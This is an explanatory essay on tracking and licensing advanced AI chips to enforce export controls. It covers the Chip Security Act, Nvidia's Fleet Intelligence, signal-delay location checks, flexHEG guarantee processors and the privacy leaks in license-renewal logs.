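On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool is meant to verify which chips the providers have and where they are, for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to visit customer sites after delivery and said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

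That number is small compared with the scale of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The requirement applies to identified cloud companies, but the shell companies that smugglers use have a strong incentive to avoid installing the agent. Unless Nvidia adds a signal-delay check or something equally hard to fake, much of the evidence about location will have to come from the site visits.

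### The Chip Security Act

Congress may impose a broader duty. The May 2025 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. A July 2025 draft lengthened the deadline to one year and listed what would count as a "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
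- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all the chips and keeps them under continuous, secure control;
- signal-delay checks from a trusted server, which the draft calls "ping-based location verification";
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can verify location with significant confidence.

The first two options need no data from the chips. An American cloud company with data centers abroad might satisfy the law by signing certificates, and an air-gapped site could submit to audits.

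The same draft would require exporters to promptly report to the Commerce Department any credible information they obtained that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Under one clause, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or location hardware on the chip. This is weaker than a ban because it leaves open what the Secretary could do under other laws.

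In the draft's second stage, the Secretary would study improvements to the required mechanisms within a year of enactment, and any the Secretary judged appropriate would become mandatory within two years after that. CSIS described an earlier version as postponing telemetry and throttling until after such a study. The July draft, a marked-up text that is hard to read in places, seems to delete workload verification and changes to the function of smuggled chips from the list of methods to study.

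The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes it as requiring, within a year, a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who says she has no legal background, reads the text as letting the Commerce Department choose among the methods. She objects that the audits are only periodic, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Her criticism is sound, though the word "periodic" wouldn't prevent the department from visiting unannounced.

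By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November, The Korea Times reported that the Senate version included the Chip Security Act but that the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

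On December 3, 2026, negotiators were still deciding what the final bill would contain. That day Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. If the bill becomes law around the end of the year and keeps its one-year deadline, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the first requirements.

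### What the checks would cost

IAPS estimated that a software-only signal-delay system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is much higher, at 100 to 500 new servers costing about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over a million chips, the upper figure would be $12.50 per chip per year. Transformer also describes a demonstration with H100 chips that used rented Google servers, so a full network might not need all those new servers.

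In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected the Commerce Department to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. CBO also said that the bill's direct requirements on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for an expensive mandate. That comparison leaves out the cost of installing and running location checks. CBO counted only a duty on companies without export licenses to supply information, because exporters already need licenses and CBO doesn't treat new license conditions as mandates.

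Audits require inspectors to travel to each site, and owners can deceive them. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from a British research institute, says smugglers can pass inspections by displaying non-functional replica servers while the real chips run elsewhere. An inspector could catch this by making every chip in the room sign a fresh nonce, which a replica can't do. The signatures would identify the chips and the visit would confirm their location, even in a facility with no outside connection.

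*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assesses location verification as a tool for enforcing export controls. Tavenner introduces it as examining what the methods can and cannot do for enforcement.

### Is tracking feasible?

The chip industry has opposed the Act largely on practical grounds. Transformer reported that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation, and warned that the bill could cost too much and still fail to meet its goals.

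Supporters reply that most of the technology is already in the chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, said this in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, and independent experts interviewed for the article agreed. Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. In November 2026, Newsroom America summarized an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible.

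The two sides are partly answering different questions. The H100 demonstration is good evidence that a chip can sign a challenge and that a server can time the answer. It is much weaker evidence of how a worldwide system would perform across thousands of sites with poor connections, or against owners trying to defeat it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls geolocation brittle and untested at scale, and the high failure rate that IAPS expected under its strictest limit partly supports that objection. But the opponents' argument is weaker against a bill that also accepts audits and certificates, since an exporter with a poorly connected site could use those instead.

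Critics also objected to the original 180-day deadline, noting that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. The July 2025 draft doesn't require new circuits, though, and IAPS thought that a software or firmware rollout might take as little as six months. Extending the deadline to one year removes much of the remaining difficulty for chips that already have suitable keys.

Opponents also compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that had a built-in way for US law enforcement to read users' communications. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that location checks do not let anyone decrypt anything. This is correct, and a signal-delay check needs to send only a nonce and a signature. But new software with network access can contain bugs that an attacker could exploit. The July 2025 draft directs the Secretary to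 examine whether stronger mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities.

Another objection is that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Huawei or another Chinese supplier. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, but also that Chinese chips remain well behind in quality and quantity. How many customers would leave probably depends on what they must disclose. A company might accept a daily proof that its chips are in Malaysia but refuse to send Nvidia a continuous record of how busy they are.

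## Choosing a design for a given governance goal

An authority needs a reason to refuse a license, so the rules it can enforce through licensing are limited by what it knows. Reports may give the authority a great deal of information, but the chip keeps computing until someone intervenes, so a report is only as useful as the action that follows. Both claims are mostly right, but they have exceptions that matter when choosing a design.

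A license issuer needs information about chips or their owners only when it wants to serve some applicants and refuse others. If it stops signing licenses altogether, every chip's license eventually runs out. A stolen chip's license also runs out, because the thief has no way to apply for the next one. When the issuer does need to be selective, its information can come from a whistleblower, a bank record or a failed audit as well as from the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes licenses partly because they let an authority act on conduct that no chip could detect.

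Nvidia now requires foreign cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence, but according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has not disclosed how it will enforce this or what the penalties are. Reports can also lead to responses other than punishment. O'Gara and colleagues expect honest owners to use location proofs as a cheap way to show that they still have their chips. A government that trusted the proofs might then decide not to extend export controls to more countries.

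### Stolen chips

A license-only design handles theft best, since stolen chips get no further licenses. Its weak point is that spare licenses stored on the server are stolen along with it. An owner could keep the spares in another building and load them one at a time, at the risk of an interruption when a delivery is late.

With a reporting design, the police learn only when and where a stolen chip last reported, and perhaps its new location if the thief connects it to the internet.

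### Three thousand chips abroad

Diversion by the owner is harder to stop. Suppose the company with 10,000 chips in Kuala Lumpur secretly ships 3,000 of them to Shenzhen, China, and keeps applying for licenses for all 10,000.

In a license-only design, the authority issues 10,000 licenses, and the company emails 3,000 of them to Shenzhen for use on smuggled chips. The authority neither detects the smuggling nor prevents the chips from running. Even if an informant later reveals that some chips were smuggled, the authority doesn't know which IDs to refuse, so it must either let those chips run or halt all 10,000.

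Usage reports do no better. The chips in Shenzhen sign accurate meter readings and the company forwards them, so the authority sees 10,000 working chips in heavy use, which might even reassure it.

A location check would catch a company that sent 3,000 chips to Shenzhen instead of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal in optical fiber needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. If a server in Singapore requires a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chips will fail the check and the authority will have their IDs. Chips sent to Jakarta, about 900 km from Singapore, could still pass. The check only limits a chip's distance from the server, so the authority would need more servers to detect chips in a nearby country.

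An inspector could find the shortfall by checking a few chips. The inspector picks device IDs at random from the authority's list and asks the company to produce each chip and have it sign a fresh nonce on the spot. With 30% of the chips gone, a sample of ten has about a 97% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.7^10). Smaller diversions require larger samples: if 500 chips were missing, a sample of ten would reveal it only 40% of the time, and the inspector would have to check 59 to have a 95% chance.

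The visit must be unannounced, or the company could fly the chips back for it. Nuclear inspections already work this way, as Rehman notes. If visits come at random and average one a year, the 3,000 chips will still run for about a year, on average, before an inspector arrives. At 10^15 operations per second each, they could do about 9.5 × 10^25 operations in that time. That is just under the 10^26 operations above which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training an AI system.

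A full count after the sample would identify the 3,000 missing chips, and the authority could then withhold their licenses. A license-only design backed by surprise inspections can therefore stop diverted chips, though slowly, without collecting any usage data.

### Hybrid designs

A hybrid design replaces the inspector with an automatic condition for renewing licenses. For example, the authority could renew a license only if the chip has passed a location check in the past week. The chips in Shenzhen would fail the check, and their renewals would stop without anyone having to open an investigation first.

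An authority could make renewal conditional on something other than location, such as a clean audit, a list of customers, or proof that the chip has used up its earlier licenses. Whatever the condition, the license is only as good as the evidence that it has been met. The chips in Jakarta would pass the location check and get their renewals.

The main drawback of a hybrid design is that mistakes can stop work. IAPS thought that more than half of honest chips might fail its strictest distance limit. That would mean many follow-up calls in a reporting design, but it could shut down a data center in a hybrid one. The authority can allow a grace period, but smugglers benefit too. If a chip may miss its checks for 30 days before losing its renewals, every diverted chip gets those 30 days on top of its remaining allowance.

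Whoever runs the servers gains power over the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that an operator could disable a particular chip by refusing to answer its location requests. It suggests making the requests anonymous, or letting a chip rely on servers run by several states.

### Known violators and emergencies

If a court finds that a company has broken the export rules, an export ban stops it from buying more chips, while refusing it licenses can also disable the chips it already has. To enforce the refusal, the licensing authority needs an up-to-date registry that links device IDs to owners. Otherwise, the company could transfer its chips to a friendly firm that applies for licenses under the firm's own name. A reporting design can help keep the registry accurate but can't disable the chips.

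The registry hardly matters if the authority wants to halt every chip it licenses in an emergency. The chips will keep running until they use up their current allowance and saved licenses, so for a quick halt the authority must have kept both small beforehand.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a related design in which a chip would stop working unless its owner installed a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. The authority could shorten the interval if needed, but only through another update, which the owner could refuse to install until the old deadline. In a sudden emergency, the chips could therefore still run for up to three months.

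Reports become useful once the halt has begun, because withholding licenses doesn't prove that the chips have stopped. An owner may have broken the license check or saved more licenses than the authority thought. Even a crude report, such as a site's power use, could expose this. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's data centers will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At about 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts before cooling, which would be hard to explain at a site that had supposedly shut down.

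### Training compute and flexHEG

Suppose a government wants companies to get approval before training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The authority issues each of a site's 10,000 chips a license for 10^21 operations, or 10^25 in total. Ten rounds of licenses add up to 10^26 operations, which the chips would use in about 116 days at full speed.

The authority can be confident that the company has done no more computation than the licenses allow, but it can't tell whether that computation went into one very large model, a hundred small ones or a weather simulation. To rule out an oversized model with licenses alone, it would have to keep the company's total permanently below 10^26 operations, which would block a great deal of harmless work. Detailed workload reports could show what the chips were used for, but they would also reveal how the company trains its models.

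*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, are meant to avoid this trade-off. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed them in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which the British research funder ARIA commissioned. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could check a rule locally and disclose only that the chip had met it.

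For a limit on training compute, the check would work roughly like this:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip puts into an intermediate result, such as an updated piece of the model.
2. When the result moves to another chip, a signed receipt with the count goes with it.
3. The next processor adds its own chip's operations to the count, taking care not to count any twice.
4. When training ends, the processors trace the receipts back to the model's random starting values and add them up.
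5. They sign a statement that the model took fewer than 10^26 operations. The exact total stays private.

A processor could also block any operation that would take a model over the limit. The receipts, unlike the licenses, are tied to the model, so the company could use its chips for other work without restriction.

To prove that it did *not* train an oversized model, a company would need receipts that account for its chips' full capacity, including idle time. In a year, 10,000 chips running at 10^15 operations per second can perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations. If the company had receipts for only 2 × 10^26, the remaining 1.2 × 10^26 would be enough to train one oversized model.

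The same approach could also verify location. A flexHEG chip could contact a server without identifying itself, use the delay to calculate its distance from the server, and sign a statement that it is in an allowed area. A data center could also show that all its chips are connected to each other, as evidence that none has left. In the Kuala Lumpur case, that would reveal that 3,000 chips were missing, provided the check ruled out a long-distance link to Shenzhen.

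A company could get around a compute limit by training several smaller models, each under the limit, and combining them outside the enclosures. The flexHEG paper offers the intuition that splitting a system this way would hurt its performance. It also says that further training on ordinary chips is somewhat unlikely to improve a model more than a tenfold increase in training compute would. If this is right, a government worried about models trained with 10^26 operations should be careful about letting any model above roughly 10^25 leave the enclosures.

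### Renting chips to a barred customer

In a rental, the 10,000 chips stay in Kuala Lumpur with their owner, and the customer sends jobs over the internet. Companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but apparently they could rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centers opened in Southeast Asia to serve them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

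The Bureau changed course with an interim final rule that it released on November 16, 2026. Under the rule's main test, as described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs an export license (the legal permit, not a license token) if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that gives a barred company access to a large amount of computing power. A company is barred if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a listed group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

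The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of computing power. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure that The Vanguard USA repeats. Linked data centers count together, and rentals through an intermediary count too. The rule also applies to chips already in place, so an operator needs authorization if its data center starts renting to a barred company after delivery. Operators that were already renting to barred companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until about mid-February 2027. The rule also covers remote access used to train models for barred companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

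Enforcement depends on the records suppliers are expected to keep of how a data center checks who owns its customers. A data center that cannot or will not answer questions about this is a warning sign. The Bureau's January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, had already imposed a similar duty, requiring buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. Nvidia has started asking cloud companies to promise that barred firms won't use its chips remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, citing CNBC.

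Chip-level controls would add little to these checks. Suppose the company in Kuala Lumpur rents 3,000 H100s, four times the threshold, to a firm with a Chinese parent. Every chip passes its location check. The meters show heavy use, which is normal for rented chips, and all the licenses go to chips that are where they should be. FlexHEG wouldn't help either, because its designers accept that a chip cannot verify who benefits from a computation. That information is in contracts and ownership records, which a shell company can falsify.

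If the authority learns of a customer it wants cut off, it can't use licenses to block that customer alone. Each license unlocks a particular chip, and a cloud operator can move the customer's jobs to other chips within minutes. The authority would have to withhold licenses from the whole site until the operator dropped the customer. A hybrid design could require the operator to submit a customer list with every license renewal, but the operator could leave names off it.

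FlexHEG could help keep a barred company from using a model that someone else trained on its behalf. The guarantee processor could encrypt the finished model so that it would run only on approved chips, making it useless to a customer without them.

The rule itself has a gap that no chip design would close. It adds up computing power at one data center or at linked ones, so a barred firm could rent 3,500 chips, split evenly among five unconnected sites, and would seem to stay under the threshold at each. The firm could not easily combine those chips for a single training run, though.

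The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand the Bureau's authority. It also notes that the Bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, that bill was still a proposal after the rule came out. The Bureau maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

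The rule also requires export licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts chips for companies with US headquarters if the seller reports each month who received them, where they went and how many there were. This is a hybrid design carried out through paperwork, since the permission depends on the reports.

### A treaty between rivals

Two rival states that agreed to limit AI training would each want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to hand over its data center logs. Licenses issued by one side alone would be unacceptable, because that side could switch off the other's computers. The two could instead require both signatures on every license. They might also want proof that no license exists for a given chip, which would show that the chip is idle even if inspectors cannot enter the building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled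 Guarantees for AI Compute* calls such proof useful but notes that it is harder to produce than proof that a license exists.

Local checking suits rival states better. Each state could prove that none of its models exceeded the agreed limit while keeping everything else secret. It could also make a "binding commitment" by setting its own chips to follow a rule for a fixed period, with no way to undo the setting. The other state could verify that the rule is in force but would not control the chips.

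Both states would first have to trust the hardware. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that this would require the states to agree on a design, oversee the factories, and register chip plants, data centers and the relevant chips. The states would also have to keep track of powerful chips that lack the mechanism, because a state could train a forbidden model on those. If they could not design a processor together, each could build its own, and every device would contain both and lock down if the processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

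Another proposal is to test about one in every 1,000 finished devices in great detail. If a state had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of testing at least one would be 63%. This makes sampling a reasonable defense against secret training, which needs many chips, but a poor one against model theft, which may need only one compromised device. A single device would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being tested.

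A treaty also depends on what happens after a violation is detected. In a simple model from the flexHEG work, an agreement can hold if states detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the AI race at 75% or less. The states must also believe that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and must not value winning far above the existing balance of power. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but they show why a report that arrives a year late might not be enough.

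### How much of the gap flexHEG closes

FlexHEG closes most of the gap between reporting and license-only designs when the chip can measure the relevant fact, such as its location, its connections to other chips or the operations that went into a model. The authority could then enforce a rule without collecting the data behind it. FlexHEG closes none of the gap when the chip can't detect the fact, such as who is paying for a job or what somebody will do with the result. For example, a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

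Dalrymple originally proposed a more ambitious design, in which chips would enforce an agreed set of rules and send nothing back, and no authority would know who owned them or where they were. The 2025 report concludes that this probably isn't feasible, at least at first. Nobody can yet define every safety rule precisely enough for a chip to check, and early devices will need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors need a list of owners and locations, so the design would lose some privacy from the start. According to the report, early versions also probably couldn't stop a later update from adding a requirement to report. Preventing that would take a precise technical definition of "phoning home" and a layer of firmware that nobody could change.

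Much of the hardware also does not exist yet. The system's designers want an enclosure that can withstand tampering by a determined state, but they note that there is no suitable standard for tamper protection on AI chips. They also list methods for counting operations across many chips as unfinished work. Open-source security chip designs such as OpenTitan offer a starting point for the guarantee processor, but the designers think the full system could take several years. An early version might use a modified network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras in place of the enclosure.

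Proponents of guarantee processors had hoped that US export policy would create demand for them, and pointed to the security requirements in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The Chip Security Act could create some demand for location checks, but it would not require a guarantee processor.

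The table compares the designs on each goal, without the help of inspections.

| Goal | Reporting | License-only | Hybrid | Adding flexHEG's local checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make stolen chips useless | No | Yes, once the allowance and saved licenses run out | Yes, after the same delay | Could also disable a chip if the thief opens the enclosure |
| Detect diversion | Yes, if location checks are precise enough | No | Yes, and stops the chips that fail | Could confirm location without revealing it |
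| Cut off a known violator | No | Yes, with an accurate registry of owners | Yes, with an accurate registry of owners | Still needs an expiring license |
| Halt all chips in an emergency | No, but can show whether chips have stopped | Yes, after a delay set in advance | Yes, and can show whether chips have stopped | Still needs an expiring license |
| Cap or verify training compute | Can verify, but exposes detailed data | Caps an owner's total, not a single model | Caps the total and can verify single models | Could cap a single model privately, though owners might split models up |
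| Block rental to a barred customer | No | Only after a tip, and by halting the whole site | Only if the operator names its customers honestly | Cannot identify the customer, but could limit where a model runs |
| Verify a treaty between rivals | Reveals too much | Only if both sides sign | Reveals too much and needs both signatures | Best fit, but needs hardware both sides trust |

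## What license renewal reveals about the chip owner

A license-only design sends no usage reports, but the owner still has to obtain licenses, and whoever handles the requests can keep a record of them. In the simplest case, that record is a list of device IDs. In other designs, it can show how hard the chips are working each day. CNAS described operating licenses as a form of governance that needs no secret monitoring, and added that somebody would have to track who owns the chips. The owner knows most of what is in a renewal log, having sent it, but may not realize how much other people can infer from it.

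### How to audit a renewal scheme

An audit needs only a description of the messages, so a reviewer can do one before any hardware exists:

1. List every message that crosses the boundary of the site, in either direction. Include error messages and anything a chip sends after a restart.
2. For each message, write down every field, the time it leaves, who sends it and the route it takes.
3. Name everyone who handles the message or could intercept it, and mark the fields each of them can read.
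4. Go through the events the owner might want to keep private, such as a purchase, a sale, a power failure or the start of a large training run. Ask which messages would look different, or arrive at a different time, if the event happened.
5. Repeat step 4 for someone who has saved a year of messages and can compare them with other records, such as sales invoices.

For the counter version of Petrie's 2024 firmware design, steps 1 and 2 produce a short list:

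| Message | Fields | Time | Sender and route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Device IDs; optionally the owner, purpose and location | When chips enter service, and whenever the authority wants an update | Owner to authority, by email or web portal |
| Licenses | Device ID, license number, allowance, authority's signature | With each batch | Authority to owner, possibly through the chipmaker |
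| Proof of use, if the authority requires it | Number of licenses used, chip's signature | Before the next batch | Chip to owner to authority |

The data in the second row is easy to overlook because it travels toward the owner. Unless the sender encrypts the licenses as well as signing them, anyone on the return route can read which chips they are for and how much work each chip may do.

### Who sees what

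Three kinds of observer matter: the authority, the firm that distributes the licenses, and anyone watching the network.

The authority learns the most about the owner, since it receives the application and signs every license. It holds the same data on every other owner, which makes its records a target for spies. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a monitoring agency could attract attackers even if it never misused its own access.

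The chipmaker may distribute the licenses. Petrie thinks chipmakers should not decide who gets a license, because they might, for example, want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one, but he suggests they could deliver approved licenses from their existing servers to spare the regulator the technical work. A chipmaker in that role would know which device IDs collected licenses, when, and from what network address, though it would never see the application form. It could match the IDs with its sales records.

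A chip supplier would have commercial reasons to monitor how its chips are used. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip companies could gain from monitoring if it helped them keep products to their intended uses, since some customers have linked cheap gaming GPUs together for AI training in breach of Nvidia's terms. A supplier who could tell that a customer's chips were nearly always busy would also know that the customer would soon need more, which would help the supplier negotiate prices.

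If the owner encrypts the messages, someone watching the network, such as an internet provider, intelligence service or intruder, sees only their addresses, times and sizes. Regular traffic to a license server suggests that the site runs licensed chips, and the message sizes may show how many. In Petrie's 2025 design, each chip sends about 10 kB of nonces per renewal. At that rate, an encrypted upload of 100 MB points to about 10,000 chips, and one of 105 MB to about 10,500.

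### What device IDs, addresses and forms give away

The device IDs show how many chips the owner has, and a chipmaker that knows the model behind each ID can also add up their computing power. Sending random nonces without IDs doesn't hide the number of chips, because an observer can divide the number of nonces by the number of security blocks per chip.

The authority may already know the fleet size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a registry in which owners record their chips and locations with a central regulator, and every sale updates the entry. A regulator with such a registry learns nothing about fleet size from renewals, but a distributor or intruder without access to it learns a great deal.

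A registry lists the chips a company owns, including those still in boxes, while license renewals show which ones are in use. If 2,000 new chip IDs appear in the renewal log in March, the company has probably switched on a new data hall, perhaps months before it tells investors. If IDs stop appearing, the chips may have failed, been retired or gone into storage.

**Resale.** When a chip's ID appears under a different applicant's name, the most likely explanation is a sale. The chip could also have moved to a subsidiary, or the owner could have hired a contractor to handle its licenses. A seller who wants to hide the sale can keep applying on the buyer's behalf, so the name in the log stays the same. Checking for name changes therefore detects ordinary resales more reliably than smuggling.

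**Location.** A license server that receives requests over the internet normally logs the address each one came from, even if it wasn't designed to verify location. This gives it some of the evidence used in location checks. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using address databases and the path data takes through the network as supporting evidence in these checks, but not as sufficient evidence alone. If 6,000 chips renew from one address and 4,000 from another, the company probably has two sites, with its chips split between them in those numbers. But if the company sends all its requests through its head office, the log shows only that address.

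An authority has a motive to use such evidence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes an authority that can refuse renewal if a chip has moved to a prohibited jurisdiction or has links to a disallowed actor. A bare license request proves neither, so an authority with that rule must get its evidence elsewhere, add fields to the request, or draw conclusions from the log.

In Petrie's 2025 design, every restart forces a new license request, so the requests can reveal power failures. Ten thousand requests within a few minutes, days before they are due, probably mean that the whole site lost power. Requests that move through the fleet in groups of a few hundred look like planned maintenance, and repeated requests from one chip probably mean it is faulty. Information about an outage can be sensitive because a saboteur could learn whether an attack worked, and a customer could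 learn whether the operator is hiding poor reliability. The 2024 counter version gives a weaker signal because a restarted chip loads its next saved license. The owner runs short of licenses sooner than expected, but nobody outside can tell which day the power failed.

License applicants may have to state what the chips are for. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, one option is to license a specific large training run, perhaps after the developer has passed an audit, and another is to require a license for any use of the chip. Under the first option, the authority learns of the run before it starts, but an owner applying for a general license need not reveal any plans.

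Petrie also mentions that future licenses might permit work only on particular model weights or approved workloads. Each request would then have to identify the model in some way, and the log would record which models the owner runs and on how many chips.

The authority usually can't verify the purpose an owner states. An owner can hide the real purpose by lying on the form, so most of the privacy loss falls on honest owners.

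### What the timing of renewals reveals

How often a chip needs a new license depends on how fast it uses one up, which depends on what the license counts. Suppose the company in Kuala Lumpur starts a large training run, and use of its 10,000 chips rises from 40% to 95%. The figures below are calculated from assumed license sizes, not measured on a real system.

If licenses count operations, renewals make the change in use obvious. A chip that can do 10^15 operations per second uses up a license for 10^21 operations in 28.9 days at 40% use and in 12.2 days at 95%, so the fleet's renewals rise from about 346 a day to about 821. If the chips renew on different days, an observer can see the jump on the day the run begins. If they all renew together, the observer may have to wait up to 12 days for the next round.

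The observer can also estimate the size of the run. The extra 475 licenses a day represent 4.75 × 10^23 operations, so after 60 days the run has used about 2.9 × 10^25 operations, provided the company's other work hasn't changed. When renewals fall back to 346 a day, the run is probably over, and a rival with access to the log could guess that a new model is coming. O'Gara and colleagues worry about this kind of leak because developers who learn that a competitor is ahead, or nearly level, may rush and take less care over safety.

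Still, the count doesn't show what the work is. A big new customer could produce the same jump as a training run.

Clock cycles reveal less about the owner, but how much less depends on whether idle chips have a program loaded. In *The Model Parking Tax* (2026), a study of the power that idle GPUs draw, H100s ran at 345 MHz with no program loaded and at 1,980 MHz with one loaded, even when they did no work. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) calls this second state "execution-idle," meaning that a program occupies the chip but there is almost no visible activity.

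An idle chip therefore uses up a cycle-counting license as fast as a busy one only while it has a program loaded. With nothing loaded, it takes nearly six times as long. For the same change from 40% to 95% use, the number of renewals would be:

| What the license counts | Size of license | Renewals per day at 40% use | Renewals per day at 95% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10^21 operations | 346 | 821 |
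| Clock cycles, with a program loaded on every chip | 10^15 cycles | 1,711 | 1,711 |
| Clock cycles, with no program on idle chips | 10^15 cycles | 863 | 1,640 |
| Calendar time | 7 days | 1,429 | 1,429 |

In the second row, each chip is busy for part of the time but keeps its program loaded throughout, so the renewals show only that the chips are switched on. In the third row, 4,000 chips are in use at first and 9,500 later, while the others have no program loaded, so the renewals reveal the company's training run almost as clearly as licenses that count operations would. A real chip adjusts its clock speed to its workload, so renewals would vary a little even in the second row. To measure only powered-on time, a designer would have to count the ticks of a fixed-speed clock.

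Calendar licenses expire on a fixed date regardless of how the chip is used, so the timing of renewals doesn't reveal the chip's workload or how long it was powered on. Renewals still show which device IDs are in use.

Scher and Thiergart note that a license could carry both a fixed amount of work and an expiry date, so that a chip renews at whichever limit it reaches first. If the license above also expired after 14 days, a chip at 40% use would renew every 14 days and a chip at 95% every 12.2 days. Below about 83% use, the expiry date would come first, so the authority could infer workload from renewal timing only when a chip was busier than that.

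If a license counted the data moved between chips, each renewal would suggest that the owner was running large jobs across many chips, while thousands of small jobs would barely affect how often the license needed renewing. A license that counted energy would track workload fairly well, because a chip draws much less power when idle. In *The Model Parking Tax*, an idle H100 with a program loaded drew about 122 watts, compared with roughly 700 at full power.

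Smaller licenses reveal more about the owner's activity because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, they must be renewed more often. They leave the right size as an open question. A license for 10^19 operations would last less than three hours at full speed. An observer could then probably see the renewal rate rise in the morning and fall at night if the company was serving users in one region, whereas a training run would keep the rate nearly flat. The authority could stop the chips sooner, but it would also receive something close to an hourly record of their activity.

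Restarts distort all these estimates. A chip that loses its unused allowance at every shutdown renews sooner than its workload alone would require, so an observer might mistake frequent power failures for heavy use.

### The nonce as a covert channel

A random nonce is a convenient place to hide information, because well-encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key. The owner could inspect every nonce that leaves the site without detecting hidden data. One of Petrie's security goals is that nobody should be able to use the security blocks to smuggle data out of a chip.

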